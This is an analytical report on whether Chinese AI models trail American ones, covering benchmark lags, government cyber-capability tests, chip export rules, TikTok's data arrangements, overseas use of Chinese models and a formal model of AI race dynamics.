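Kimi K3 was unusually good at the things the first index measures. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and none tested hacking, very long documents or advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2.

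The model with the higher benchmark score isn't always better to work with. Kimi K3 may have beaten Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own selection of benchmarks, but Cloutier and colleagues preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. They gave two reasons: Anthropic had built better software around its model, and developers can raise their scores on public benchmarks by training on very similar tasks.

### A harder test

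The British and American governments jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven.

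The other test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. A model had to turn each flaw into a working attack. The most severe attacks let an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models produced an attack of this kind for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

These results are preliminary and cover one field. The simulated network had no defenders, and the testers turned off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results from those models. But the tests required long chains of correct steps, and a model that often makes small mistakes rarely finishes one. The results suggest that Kimi K3 was further behind on the hardest autonomous work than the few weeks it trailed by on the Intelligence Index implied.

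### From a record low to a new widening

Chinese models gained ground in the first half of 2026. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) plotted the lag of open-weight models on the Intelligence Index and extended the trend line, which reached zero on 3 December. Dborin did not take this projection seriously, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Much of the improvement on the Intelligence Index had come from coding. On 3 December, Raschka's figure for the lag on the Progress Index was 93 days.

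Cloutier and colleagues think the gap moves in cycles. An American company finds a new way to make models more useful and jumps ahead, and its competitors work out what it did and catch up. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first model that reasoned at length, and about five months to match Opus 4.5, which started the current period of coding agents. SemiAnalysis sees the catch-up time halving in each period, but three periods are very few for a trend, and its analysts chose the benchmarks for each. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also found that the gap "resets every release cycle". On 1 September, the gap was five points on Epoch AI's index.

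Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 that day and Fable 5.2 in November. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174 on its Capabilities Index, up from 160 for Fable 5 in June. American models had therefore gained as much in five months as they previously had in a year.

Reports of a record low came in between. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap had shrunk to around 3%, from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The drop to 3% followed DeepSeek's release of V4.1 Flash in September. But the same article mentions that Stanford University's AI Index had put the gap at 2.7% in March, so the figure was a record only within Bloomberg's own series. A percentage of an index score is also hard to interpret, since the last few points on many tests are the hardest to gain.

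The November reports were mostly about the future. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) warned that American restrictions could widen the gap. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) thought Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Neither contradicts the October estimate, which was based on comparing scores that models had already achieved.

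The best recent measurement shows little change in the time lag. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind in early December. The gap in points may well have grown during the autumn because the American models improved quickly. On 3 December, Fable 5.2 led by 368 points to 337. Raschka's figures also leave out Chinese models without public weights.

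Chinese developers have caught up faster than at least one forecast suggested. In July, scaling01 estimated that they would match Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April, around March 2027. Mythos Preview is about as capable as Fable 5, which Kimi K3.1 Pro passed on the Progress Index in November, less than five months after Fable 5 came out. The forecast used Epoch AI's index, so the comparison is loose.

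### What each side has to train with

Epoch AI also estimates how many calculations it took to train each model. The figures below are in units of 10²⁴, and those for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

| Model | Released | Training calculations | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 | 146 |
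| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months later, using about an eleventh of the computation. It used less even than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Chinese developers have evidently become very efficient, probably in part because they had to. Following also takes fewer resources than leading, since followers already know which approaches work and can use distillation. Computing power alone doesn't guarantee a lead, since xAI used far more of it for Grok 4 than OpenAI did for GPT-5 and got a lower score.

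The Qwen and Kimi models allow a rough comparison of the effects of text and computing power. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on more than twice as many tokens as Moonshot used for Kimi K2, the basis of K2 Thinking, but the two models took similar amounts of computation and got almost the same score. If the quantity of text had been the main limit, Qwen should have scored clearly higher. However, this is only one pair of models, and Kimi's came out later and may have had better text or training methods.

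Estimates of how many chips each country has are uncertain, because companies and governments keep many data centres secret. In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of known AI supercomputer capacity and China about 15%. Its inventory covered only a minority of the world's capacity. It also counted machines by location, so chips that Chinese companies rented in Malaysia counted towards Malaysia's share.

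A chip shortage affects much more than the final training run, because a company also needs chips to test new ideas, run reinforcement learning and serve customers. If it has to choose between these, it will usually run fewer experiments, which makes it harder to find the next method first. Benchmarks don't measure how many customers a company can serve or how long a model takes to answer, so they understate the effect of a shortage.

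### The November 2026 rule

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese developers got around these restrictions by renting American chips in other countries. According to The Business Times, the New York Times reported that the company Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), an article on the German technology site KIberblick, cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to Kimi K3.

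On 19 November 2026 a new rule took effect that aims to stop this. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, said it wanted to ensure that companies could not get around the existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the main terms:

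- **Who needs a licence.** A company needs one to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide a lot of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies count as Chinese.
- **The limit.** The rule allows up to 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, across all such customers of one data centre. KIberblick translates this into about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s. Data centres that are networked to work as one share a single limit.
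- **Existing customers.** Data centres that already exceed the limit must get a licence within 90 days, which means by 17 February 2027.
- **Five more countries.** Advanced chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

By a rough calculation, a cluster at the 750-chip limit would need more than seven months to repeat the training of Kimi K2.5 and about seven years to repeat that of GPT-5. This assumes the chips are H100s, which can each do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and that the training run gets about 40% of that, as large runs typically do. A Chinese company could rent 750 chips in each of several unconnected data centres. This would help with experiments and serving customers, but not much with training one large model.

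The effect will depend on enforcement. A supplier breaks the rule only if it knows who will use the chips, and Chinese companies can work through intermediaries. They can also use their own data centres in China, some of which have American chips, and buy more chips from Chinese makers such as Huawei.

People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company usually releases a major model every six months, and that the interval could stretch to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad. Kimi K4 would then come out in mid-2027 at the earliest. Because the backward-looking lag grows by a day every day, a model three months behind at release is nine months behind after six months and fifteen after twelve. Other Chinese companies would probably release something better in the meantime, so China's overall lag should grow less.

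### Money

Chinese developers also have much less revenue to spend. Z.ai took in $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, and its revenue had doubled every year since 2022. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualized revenue in August 2026 at more than $65 billion. Even if Z.ai doubled its revenue again in 2026, Anthropic would earn about 300 times as much. The gap would be smaller for larger companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which can pay for AI out of their profits from shopping and advertising.

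Besides earning revenue, Chinese AI companies can raise money from investors, who are clearly willing to back them. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, and by July the stock market valued it at $65 billion. More capital would help these companies hire people, rent chips and buy data, but export controls would still prevent them from buying chips that the seller has no licence to deliver.

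### What Chinese researchers blame

People who work in Chinese AI rarely name a lack of data as the main obstacle. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Lin Junyang, formerly of Qwen, both pointed to computing power. In October, Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China needed to catch up in advanced chips, the basic design of AI systems and the technology around them.

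Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, complained that China has built a lot of computing capacity, but its chipmakers use different software systems, so developers lose time adapting their models to each kind of chip. American developers mostly write for Nvidia's software. A Chinese chip that has the same specifications as a foreign one may therefore be less useful in practice.

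These statements are only moderately good evidence, since few executives would tell a reporter that their models depend on the outputs of American ones. But executives have no obvious reason to hide a shortage of ordinary text or user records, which the Chinese government is spending money to fix.

### What would show that data was the constraint

Chinese developers could test whether text or computing power limits their models more. A team could train one version with twice the computing power and the same text, and another with the same computing power and twice as much text to choose from. If the second version improved more, text would be the tighter limit. Teams surely run small versions of this test when they plan a training run, but they rarely publish the results.

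Outsiders have to judge whether data is the reason from the models' strengths and weaknesses. If Chinese models lacked Western text, they should do worst on knowledge that people mostly write down in English, such as science. CAISI found nearly the opposite. V4 was close to the American models in science and mathematics but far behind in hacking, rewriting programs and abstract puzzles. Web pages would not help much with the puzzles, because their designers made them to be unfamiliar.

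The weakness in long programming and hacking tasks is harder to interpret. American companies have records of many professionals using coding agents, and a lack of this Western user data might explain part of the gap. But a chip shortage would cause the same weakness, because each attempt at such a task can run for hours, so reinforcement learning on them takes a lot of computing power. A good test would be a Chinese company that gained many foreign programmers as customers but no additional chips. If its models then caught up on long tasks faster than its Chinese competitors' models, the new user records were probably the reason.

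Amazon has American customers, a vast supply of chips and all the English text it wants. On 1 December it released the weights of Ergo, the best American open-weight model on the Progress Index. By 3 December, Ergo was 177 days behind the leading closed models, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Western data and chips are evidently not enough to keep up with the leading models, and Moonshot must have been doing something better with less of both.

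The restrictions of late 2026 could provide more evidence if developers that rented chips abroad are compared with those that used Chinese chips. Anthropic's new safeguards cut off American model outputs at about the same time as the Commerce Department cut off rented chips, so a general slowdown among Chinese developers would not show which mattered more. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, so the loss of rented chips should matter less to it than to Moonshot. If companies like Meituan keep to their usual schedule after the February deadline while those that rented abroad fall behind, the cause is probably the loss of computing power. If both groups slow down equally, the loss of American outputs becomes the more likely explanation.

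## Are Chinese AI products winning users abroad, and do those users supply data?

Chinese AI products have won many users abroad, but most of the recent users supply Chinese developers with little data. TikTok's American users supplied data for years, until a mostly American joint venture took over their records in January 2026. Chinese language models have spread abroad largely as free downloads that run on other companies' computers, and the user records stay on those computers. In this section, "Western data" means records of what people in Western markets watch, buy, type and correct.

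### The feedback loop and the cold start

The growth a company gets from Lee's feedback loop (users, data, a better product, more users) depends on how much each step affects the next. Suppose an advertising campaign brings a video app 10% more users, their data make its recommendations 1% better, and that improvement attracts another 2%. Those new users bring in another 0.4% in the same way, and so on, for a total gain of 12.5%.

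In general, if each round of growth produces a fraction g of itself in the next round, the total is the first gain divided by (1 − g). In this invented example g is 0.2, so the loop adds only 25% to the campaign's initial gain. Growth would sustain itself only if g reached 1, and diminishing returns push g down as a company gets bigger. The Bing study suggests that g is low in web search.

A company entering a new country has the opposite problem. Without local data its product is poor, so few people use it and it collects little data. Engineers call this a cold start. Some products get past it much faster than others. A lender may wait a year to learn whether a borrower repays, while a short-video app can record about 120 reactions from one person who watches 15-second videos for half an hour.

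### How TikTok found its first Western users

According to the policy site Legis1, ByteDance refined its recommendation algorithm in a Chinese news app and used it for Douyin, the short-video app it launched in 2016. The company released TikTok for other countries in 2017. That November it agreed to buy Musical.ly, an app for short lip-sync videos, for a reported $800 million to $1 billion. Musical.ly's founders worked in Shanghai, but the app was popular with American teenagers.

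In August 2018 ByteDance moved Musical.ly's roughly 100 million monthly users to TikTok, along with their accounts and videos. It also spent close to $1 billion on advertising that year, the Wall Street Journal reported. ByteDance therefore used money to overcome the shortage of users and data that a new app faces, which few start-ups could afford to do.

Musical.ly is the better evidence that a Chinese company can enter Western markets without Western user data. It reached the top of the American app store in 2015 without a large app in China or a rich parent company. Its founders started with a product that teenagers liked and got user data afterwards.

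### What TikTok learned locally

In December 2021 the New York Times published a simplified version of TikTok's ranking formula from an internal document:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

Each P is the predicted probability that the viewer will take a particular action on the video, E is the predicted watching time, and each V is the value TikTok puts on the action. Suppose a like is worth 10 points, a comment 20, a play 1, and each second of watching 1. A cooking video with a 5% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a comment, a 90% chance of being played and 12 expected seconds of watching scores 13.6. A dance video with the same chance of being played and twice the chance of a like and a comment, but 6 expected seconds, scores 8.3, so the viewer sees the cooking video first.

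TikTok could bring the formula, the software and perhaps the values from China. It had to learn most of the probabilities from local viewers, because a joke that holds people's attention in Chengdu may bore people in Ohio. Asia Tech Review's *TikTok US deal looks like a major win for ByteDance* says the app is unusually good at learning from what each person interacts with, and that Facebook and X are much worse at it. TikTok's design helps because it fills the screen with one video at a time, so a swipe is a clear signal about that video.

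These data also go out of date quickly. In 2022 ByteDance engineers described Monolith, a recommendation system that learns from user actions as they happen and can update the live model about every minute. In their tests, more frequent updates gave better predictions. A large archive of last year's viewing is less useful to such a system than a continuous supply of current data, which a company gets only while it has users.

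Data about American users reached ByteDance's staff in China. The US Justice Department told a court in 2024 that TikTok employees had sent sensitive user data through Lark, ByteDance's internal messaging system, and that the data ended up on Chinese servers, Fortune (2024) reported. TikTok had created a separate American unit to prevent this, and the software company Oracle stored the unit's data. But a former employee told Fortune (2024) that the unit rarely used its own version of Lark because colleagues elsewhere could not join. Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* argues that moving the data to Oracle did not solve the larger problem, because ByteDance still controlled the algorithm.

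### What the sale changed

A 2024 law required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok in the United States or see the app banned there. After several delays, ByteDance transferred parts of the business to the TikTok USDS Joint Venture in January 2026. It kept 19.9%, just under the law's limit of 20%. According to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, the founding press release from one of the main investors, the deal divided the business as follows:

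- **User data.** The venture holds the records of more than 200 million Americans in Oracle's cloud.
- **Algorithm.** The venture retrains the recommendation algorithm on American user data and keeps it in the same cloud.
- **Moderation.** The venture decides which content to allow.
- **Advertising, marketing and online shopping.** These stay with the American companies of TikTok's global business.

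ByteDance still owns the intellectual property in the algorithm and licenses it to the venture, according to Legis1. Fortune (2025) described an earlier version of the plan in which the venture would receive a licensed copy. ByteDance also still earns meaningful revenue from American users, according to Fortune (2026). The Atlantic Council's *TikTok’s new ownership structure doesn’t solve security concerns for Americans* notes that ByteDance remains the largest single shareholder.

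The government considers the separation real. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a Justice Department opinion from July, found that the venture operates independently and that ByteDance's systems and staff are not allowed to directly retrieve data from the secured environment. Vought's *Rescission of M-23-13* (2026), a White House budget office memo from August, allowed TikTok back on government devices. But the Justice Department took its facts about data access from a letter by the venture's general counsel.

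Tan, Reid and Doe (2026) dispute those facts. In *Procedural Motions (1) for Leave to File Amended Petition*, filed in their lawsuit in a federal appeals court, they allege that ByteDance can still take data from American users. Two of them invested in TikTok's competitors, and the third, "John Doe", is a former TikTok employee using a pseudonym. In May, Senator Markey's office (2026) raised a different risk, that ByteDance could hide something malicious in an urgent security update to the algorithm, which the venture would feel obliged to install quickly.

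If the official account is right, ByteDance has lost most of its richest Western user data, though perhaps not all of it. An advertising business normally needs to know who clicked and who bought, so the companies that stayed with TikTok's global business probably handle some American records. ByteDance can also still learn from how people elsewhere react to American videos. Neither the press release nor the Justice Department's opinion states whether ByteDance had to discard models already trained on Americans' data, though what those models learned will soon be out of date.

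Losing American users' data probably won't make TikTok much worse in Europe or Asia. It has more than a billion users worldwide, far beyond the point where extra data bring large gains, and data from French viewers are more useful for recommending videos to French viewers than American data were. The American version, with 200 million users, should also have enough data.

### Who uses Chinese language models abroad

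Developers did not need an app like Musical.ly to build language models, because they can pretrain them on public text. Chinese language models were spreading fast by the autumn of 2025. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), reports that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. In September 2025, 63% of the newly posted models there that were adapted from existing ones were based on Chinese models.

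Downloads are a weak measure of use, because a model downloaded once can serve a million customers and an automated test can download the same file a thousand times. Records from the marketplace OpenRouter come closer to actual use. In the week to 22 November 2026, its customers processed 210 trillion tokens. Six of the nine most used models were Chinese, and they handled 111 trillion tokens, or 53% of the total, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. The three American models in the top nine handled 19 trillion. A year earlier, only one Chinese model was in the top nine.

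OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) attributes 79% of November's tokens to customers whose software behaves like an agent. In October the average agent request contained 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as the average request from a person, mostly because agents keep rereading earlier instructions and results. Token counts therefore give more weight to cheap models that people leave running on long tasks. Yicai Global also warns that OpenRouter's figures leave out developers' own services, cloud platforms and consumer apps, where most people use AI.

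Some well-known Western companies build on Chinese models. The Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies* reports that Airbnb's customer service agent uses 13 models, including Alibaba's Qwen, which chief executive Brian Chesky called "fast and cheap". Cursor, a popular American coding tool, has reportedly used versions of Moonshot's Kimi, though most of its users wouldn't notice. Alibaba also names the computer maker HP and the drug company AstraZeneca as clients.

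Chinese consumer apps have done less well. *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* (Guo and Xu, 2026) reports 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT and 10 to 150 million monthly users each for Ernie Bot, Qwen and DeepSeek, whose users are mostly in China. The actual gap is wider, because ChatGPT's weekly count leaves out people who use it only once or twice a month. The paper does not count ByteDance's Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in China, but its users are also mainly Chinese.

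### Low prices and small revenues

The main attraction is price. *China isn’t trying to beat the U.S. at AI* (Ngai and Leung, 2026) reports that in late 2025 DeepSeek charged about 3 yuan (roughly 40 cents) for a million tokens of output, a twentieth of ChatGPT's price at the time. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist interviewed for DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), put Chinese prices at a tenth of those for leading American models. A weaker model with a lower price per token may still cost more overall if it uses more tokens or fails and has to start again, but DeepSeek V4 cost less in most of CAISI's tests.

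This usage brings in little money on OpenRouter. In November, open-weight models handled between 73% and 78% of the tokens, but customers spent nearly three-quarters of their money on closed models. By a rough calculation, they paid eight to ten times as much per token for closed models. Seven of the ten most used open-weight developers are Chinese, and they account for 83% of open-weight tokens, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of OpenRouter's findings. The average price across the platform fell from 88 cents per million tokens in early January to 14 cents in late November, partly because customers moved to these cheaper models.

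At 14 cents per million, the 210 trillion tokens in that November week would have cost about $29 million. By comparison, SemiAnalysis's estimate of Anthropic's annualized revenue in August works out to about $1.25 billion a week. Chinese developers received only part of the $29 million, because Chinese models cost less than average and other companies host many of them.

OpenAI's revenue had reached $12 billion by the time Guo and Xu wrote, over a hundred times what Z.ai earned in 2025. MiniMax, which runs a companion chatbot and a video generator, reported revenue of $53 million for the first nine months of 2025 as it prepared to list in Hong Kong. More than 70% of that came from outside mainland China, so a Chinese developer can find paying customers abroad, though so far on a small scale.

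Chinese developers look abroad partly because customers at home pay little. Ngai and Leung estimate that the Chinese software market is about a quarter the size of the American one, and report that Chinese firms often build their own tools instead of buying them. An investor they quote thinks AI's potential revenue depends on the cost of the office work it can replace, and Chinese salaries are much lower than American ones. Yicai Global describes foreign customers who use Chinese models for simple tasks but pay American companies for valuable ones, so these customers only partly make up for low spending in China.

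### Who sees the conversations

DeepSeek's own app sends users' questions to DeepSeek's servers, where the company can store them and may train on them. A company that downloads the model's weights instead runs the model on its own machines, and the weights are a file of numbers with no means of contacting DeepSeek. CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 this way, downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai saw none of the test questions.

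| How a foreign customer uses a Chinese model | Who can see the conversations | Who gets the customer's money |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | The developer | The developer, if the app isn't free |
| The developer's paid service for programmers | The developer, within the contract | The developer |
| Another company's cloud | The cloud company, within the contract | Mostly the cloud company |
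| A Western product built on the model | The product's maker and its host | Mostly the product's maker |
| The customer's own servers | The customer | Suppliers of chips and electricity |

When members of Congress questioned Airbnb's use of Qwen, Chesky relied on this distinction and said that Chinese companies had no access to any of Airbnb's data. Microsoft evidently made the same distinction, worrying much more about where the data went than about the model. It began offering DeepSeek's R1 from its own cloud within two weeks of the model's release, but its president, Brad Smith, told the Senate in May 2025 that Microsoft employees were not allowed to use DeepSeek's app.

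Chinese developers miss out on useful data when programmers use their models through another company's coding tool. Records of professionals working with agents are scarce, and when a programmer uses Moonshot's Kimi through Cursor, those records go to Cursor, an American company that has trained its own models on how users respond to its suggestions. Guo and Xu similarly argue that DeepSeek's free downloads help it spread but give it fewer chances to collect high-quality user data.

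Developers of open models can still get feedback from users. At least 72 local governments in China had built DeepSeek's models into their systems by March 2025, and Chinese state media reported that these systems sent feedback to DeepSeek's developers, Meinhardt and colleagues note. This requires an agreement that few Western customers would sign, though a foreign company might accept one as part of a service. 01.AI, which Lee founded in 2023, has deployed AI agents at a mining company in Perth to schedule trains and write purchase orders. Each agent retrains itself as conditions change, a company executive told Ngai and Leung. Through such a contract, 01.AI can learn things about Australian mining that it wouldn't learn if the customer only downloaded a model.

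### Why Chinese firms give their models away

Chinese developers that release open weights give up less user data than it seems, because many foreign customers would never have sent them any. An American hospital that won't use a service hosted in China may still download a Chinese model. The customer also supplies the chips, which matters a great deal to developers short of them. Guo and Xu think the lack of computing power is a major obstacle to serving users around the world, and open weights are a way around it, though they bring in no revenue.

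Developers hope to earn money indirectly from open models. Alibaba wants people who try Qwen to rent computers from its cloud business. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large clouds and work with other providers. Open models also attract outside researchers, who find faults and publish improvements that the developer can copy. Under Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, very large commercial users must credit the model, which brings the company publicity but no data.

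Some companies treat openness as temporary. A Chinese founder told Ngai and Leung that start-ups use open models "as a global hook" and then release better closed ones. Alibaba already withholds the weights of its largest Qwen models. A company that closes its models regains control of the data and revenue, but foreign customers then have to trust it with their conversations, and openness was a large part of why they were willing to use its models.

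### What Western governments restrict

American rules mostly concern the movement of data. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has limited transactions that give Chinese companies access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk. The rule applies to genetic data on more than 100 people, fingerprints or face scans of more than 1,000 people, precise locations of more than 1,000 devices, and health or financial records of more than 10,000 people. Companies may not sell such data to Chinese buyers. To hire a Chinese supplier that would handle it, they must follow security requirements meant to keep the supplier from seeing the data in usable form.

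The rule therefore makes it hard for an American insurer to send 20,000 customers' medical records to a model hosted in China, but it doesn't stop the insurer from running the same model on its own servers. The rule also doesn't treat information an app collects directly from its users as a data sale, so Americans can still share private information with DeepSeek's chatbot.

Cars face a stricter rule. From model year 2027, the Commerce Department bans the sale of passenger cars with Chinese or Russian software for automated driving or for connecting to outside networks. A ban on connection hardware from those countries follows for model year 2030. Carmakers under Chinese control can't sell connected cars in the United States even if they build them there. The rule cuts off Chinese firms, including the driverless taxi companies, from American driving data as well as customers.

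Australia, Taiwan, Texas and the US Navy banned DeepSeek from government systems within weeks of R1's release. Such bans protect state secrets but affect few users. President Trump threatened in July 2026 to block American access to Chinese models altogether, DW reported. That would be simple to enforce against an app but very hard to enforce against model files that thousands of companies have already copied.

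Europe relies on privacy law, which lets a company send personal data abroad only if the data will be protected as well there as in Europe. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could view European users' data and TikTok had not shown that Chinese law protected that data well enough. TikTok had told the inquiry that it stored no European data in China, then admitted that it had found some there. The regulator gave TikTok six months to comply or stop the transfers, and TikTok appealed.

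DeepSeek has had similar trouble on a smaller scale. In January 2025, Italy's regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data after the company said European law did not apply to it. In June, the Berlin regulator reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful because it sent Germans' data to China. South Korea suspended new downloads for two months and found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a ByteDance company without their consent.

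These cases matter more to the data argument than any device ban, because Chinese firms may keep their European users and still have to stop engineers in Beijing from seeing the records. ByteDance can adapt by spending billions of euros on data centres in Europe and training its systems there, but a start-up like DeepSeek can't easily do the same.

### Outside the West

Sheehan and Lee both expected Chinese firms to do better in emerging markets, and Chinese language models have, though partly for political reasons. Microsoft, which sells competing products, estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. It also estimated DeepSeek's share of chatbot use at 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. DeepSeek won many of its users in those three countries because its strongest competitors, the American companies, don't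 offer their chatbots there. In much of Africa, it probably matters more that DeepSeek is free.

These people mostly use DeepSeek's own app, so they supply it with data. Many write in languages that have little text on the web, and their conversations may be more useful for serving those languages than another million conversations in English or Chinese. They are less likely to provide the long professional tasks that Western programmers give to coding agents.

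Chinese companies are also selling to institutions. Singapore's national AI programme chose Alibaba's Qwen3 as the base for its main language model, which the programme adapts to Southeast Asian languages. Alibaba doesn't receive conversations from the programme's users, but Singapore publishes the adapted models, so Alibaba can study them. Huawei sells DeepSeek's models through its cloud service in South Africa and other African countries. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that an open model on a foreign company's cloud can still leave a country dependent on that company, and the host may also see the data. Cindy Chow, who runs an Alibaba fund for start-ups, told Ngai and Leung that every Chinese AI start-up plans from its first day to expand abroad, with Southeast Asia as the first choice.

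ByteDance gained customers in Indonesia by buying a company, as it had with Musical.ly. In September 2023 the government banned shopping inside social media apps, which closed TikTok's store there. That December ByteDance agreed to buy 75% of Tokopedia, one of the country's largest online marketplaces, and TikTok's shoppers could buy again. Tokopedia had served Indonesian customers for years, so ByteDance can now learn what Indonesians buy as well as what they watch. Sheehan thought Chinese firms were good at using this depth of data.

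A friendly market can close as suddenly as a Western one. India was TikTok's largest foreign market, with about 200 million users, until the government banned it and 58 other Chinese apps in June 2020. The ban came two weeks after Indian and Chinese soldiers fought on the countries' Himalayan border.

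## How do beliefs about a Chinese advantage affect the race?

Whether or not it is true, the belief that China is close behind or about to pull ahead gives American companies and officials a reason to move faster and accept fewer rules. Companies have cited Chinese competition to argue against strict limits on face recognition and for free use of copyrighted text. President Trump has cited the American lead as a reason to avoid new safeguards on AI. The data at issue vary, from user records for Facebook to public text for OpenAI and the outputs of American models in the dispute over distillation.

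### A model of the race

Race dynamics are the ways in which rivalry changes how fast, and how carefully, developers and governments proceed. The best-known model of them comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and three numbers describe each team:

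- **Capability (c)** is how good the team is at building AI, from 0 up to a maximum, μ.
- **Safety level (s)** is how many precautions it takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). This is also the probability that its AI works as intended. With probability 1 − s, the AI causes a disaster.
- **Enmity (e)** is how much the team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

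In a simple model of the race, precautions slow a team down. A team's score is its capability, c, minus its level of precaution, s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, and a disaster at 0.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team has two options:

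- **Let the leader win.** The leader's AI works with probability s, so the second team can expect s(1 − e).
- **Overtake.** The second team must make up Δ by skipping precautions, which means a safety level just below s − Δ. It can then expect slightly less than s − Δ.

Overtaking is not worth the risk if s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1.

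When enmity (e) is 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% risk of disaster, while a lead of 0.8 gives a safety level of 0.8 and a 20% risk. The leader is therefore less careful when a rival is close. Halving the enmity raises the safety levels for these two leads to 0.4 and 1.

In the model everyone knows the true lead, but a real leader acts on what it believes. Suppose, with e still at 1, that the true lead is 0.8 but exaggerated claims about Chinese data convince the leader that its lead is only 0.2. It then chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster, when it could have won with a 20% risk.

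The opposite mistake, overestimating a lead, does less harm in this example. A leader that thinks its lead is 0.8 when it is really 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.8, and a rival that knows the true lead can overtake it with a level just under 0.6. The leader loses, but the risk of disaster is about 40%, half of what it would have been if the leader had known its true lead.

Armstrong and colleagues found more generally that knowledge of capabilities increases the risk of disaster. Their formulas for two teams, with e and μ both equal to 1, give a 50% risk if neither team knows any capability, including its own, and a 67% risk if both teams know both capabilities. A team that knows neither capability can only guess how much safety it must give up to win, while a leader that sees a rival just behind gives up nearly all of it. Public rankings of American and Chinese models may therefore make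 the race more dangerous.

### What critics reject

Critics object most to the assumption that one winner takes everything. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) instead models two teams that share the market in proportion to their speed while they are still racing. If one team skips precautions and works twice as fast, it gets two-thirds of the market instead of half. But if there is a one-in-four chance that customers find out and stop buying, its expected share falls to half, so it gains nothing by skipping precautions, not counting the money it saves or the prize for finishing first.

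The present market doesn't look much like a race with one prize. Chinese models trail the best American ones but still handle much of the traffic on OpenRouter. Those who defend the winner-takes-all assumption are thinking of a future system, perhaps one that improves itself too fast for any competitor to catch up. We can't tell from sales in 2026 whether such a system is possible.

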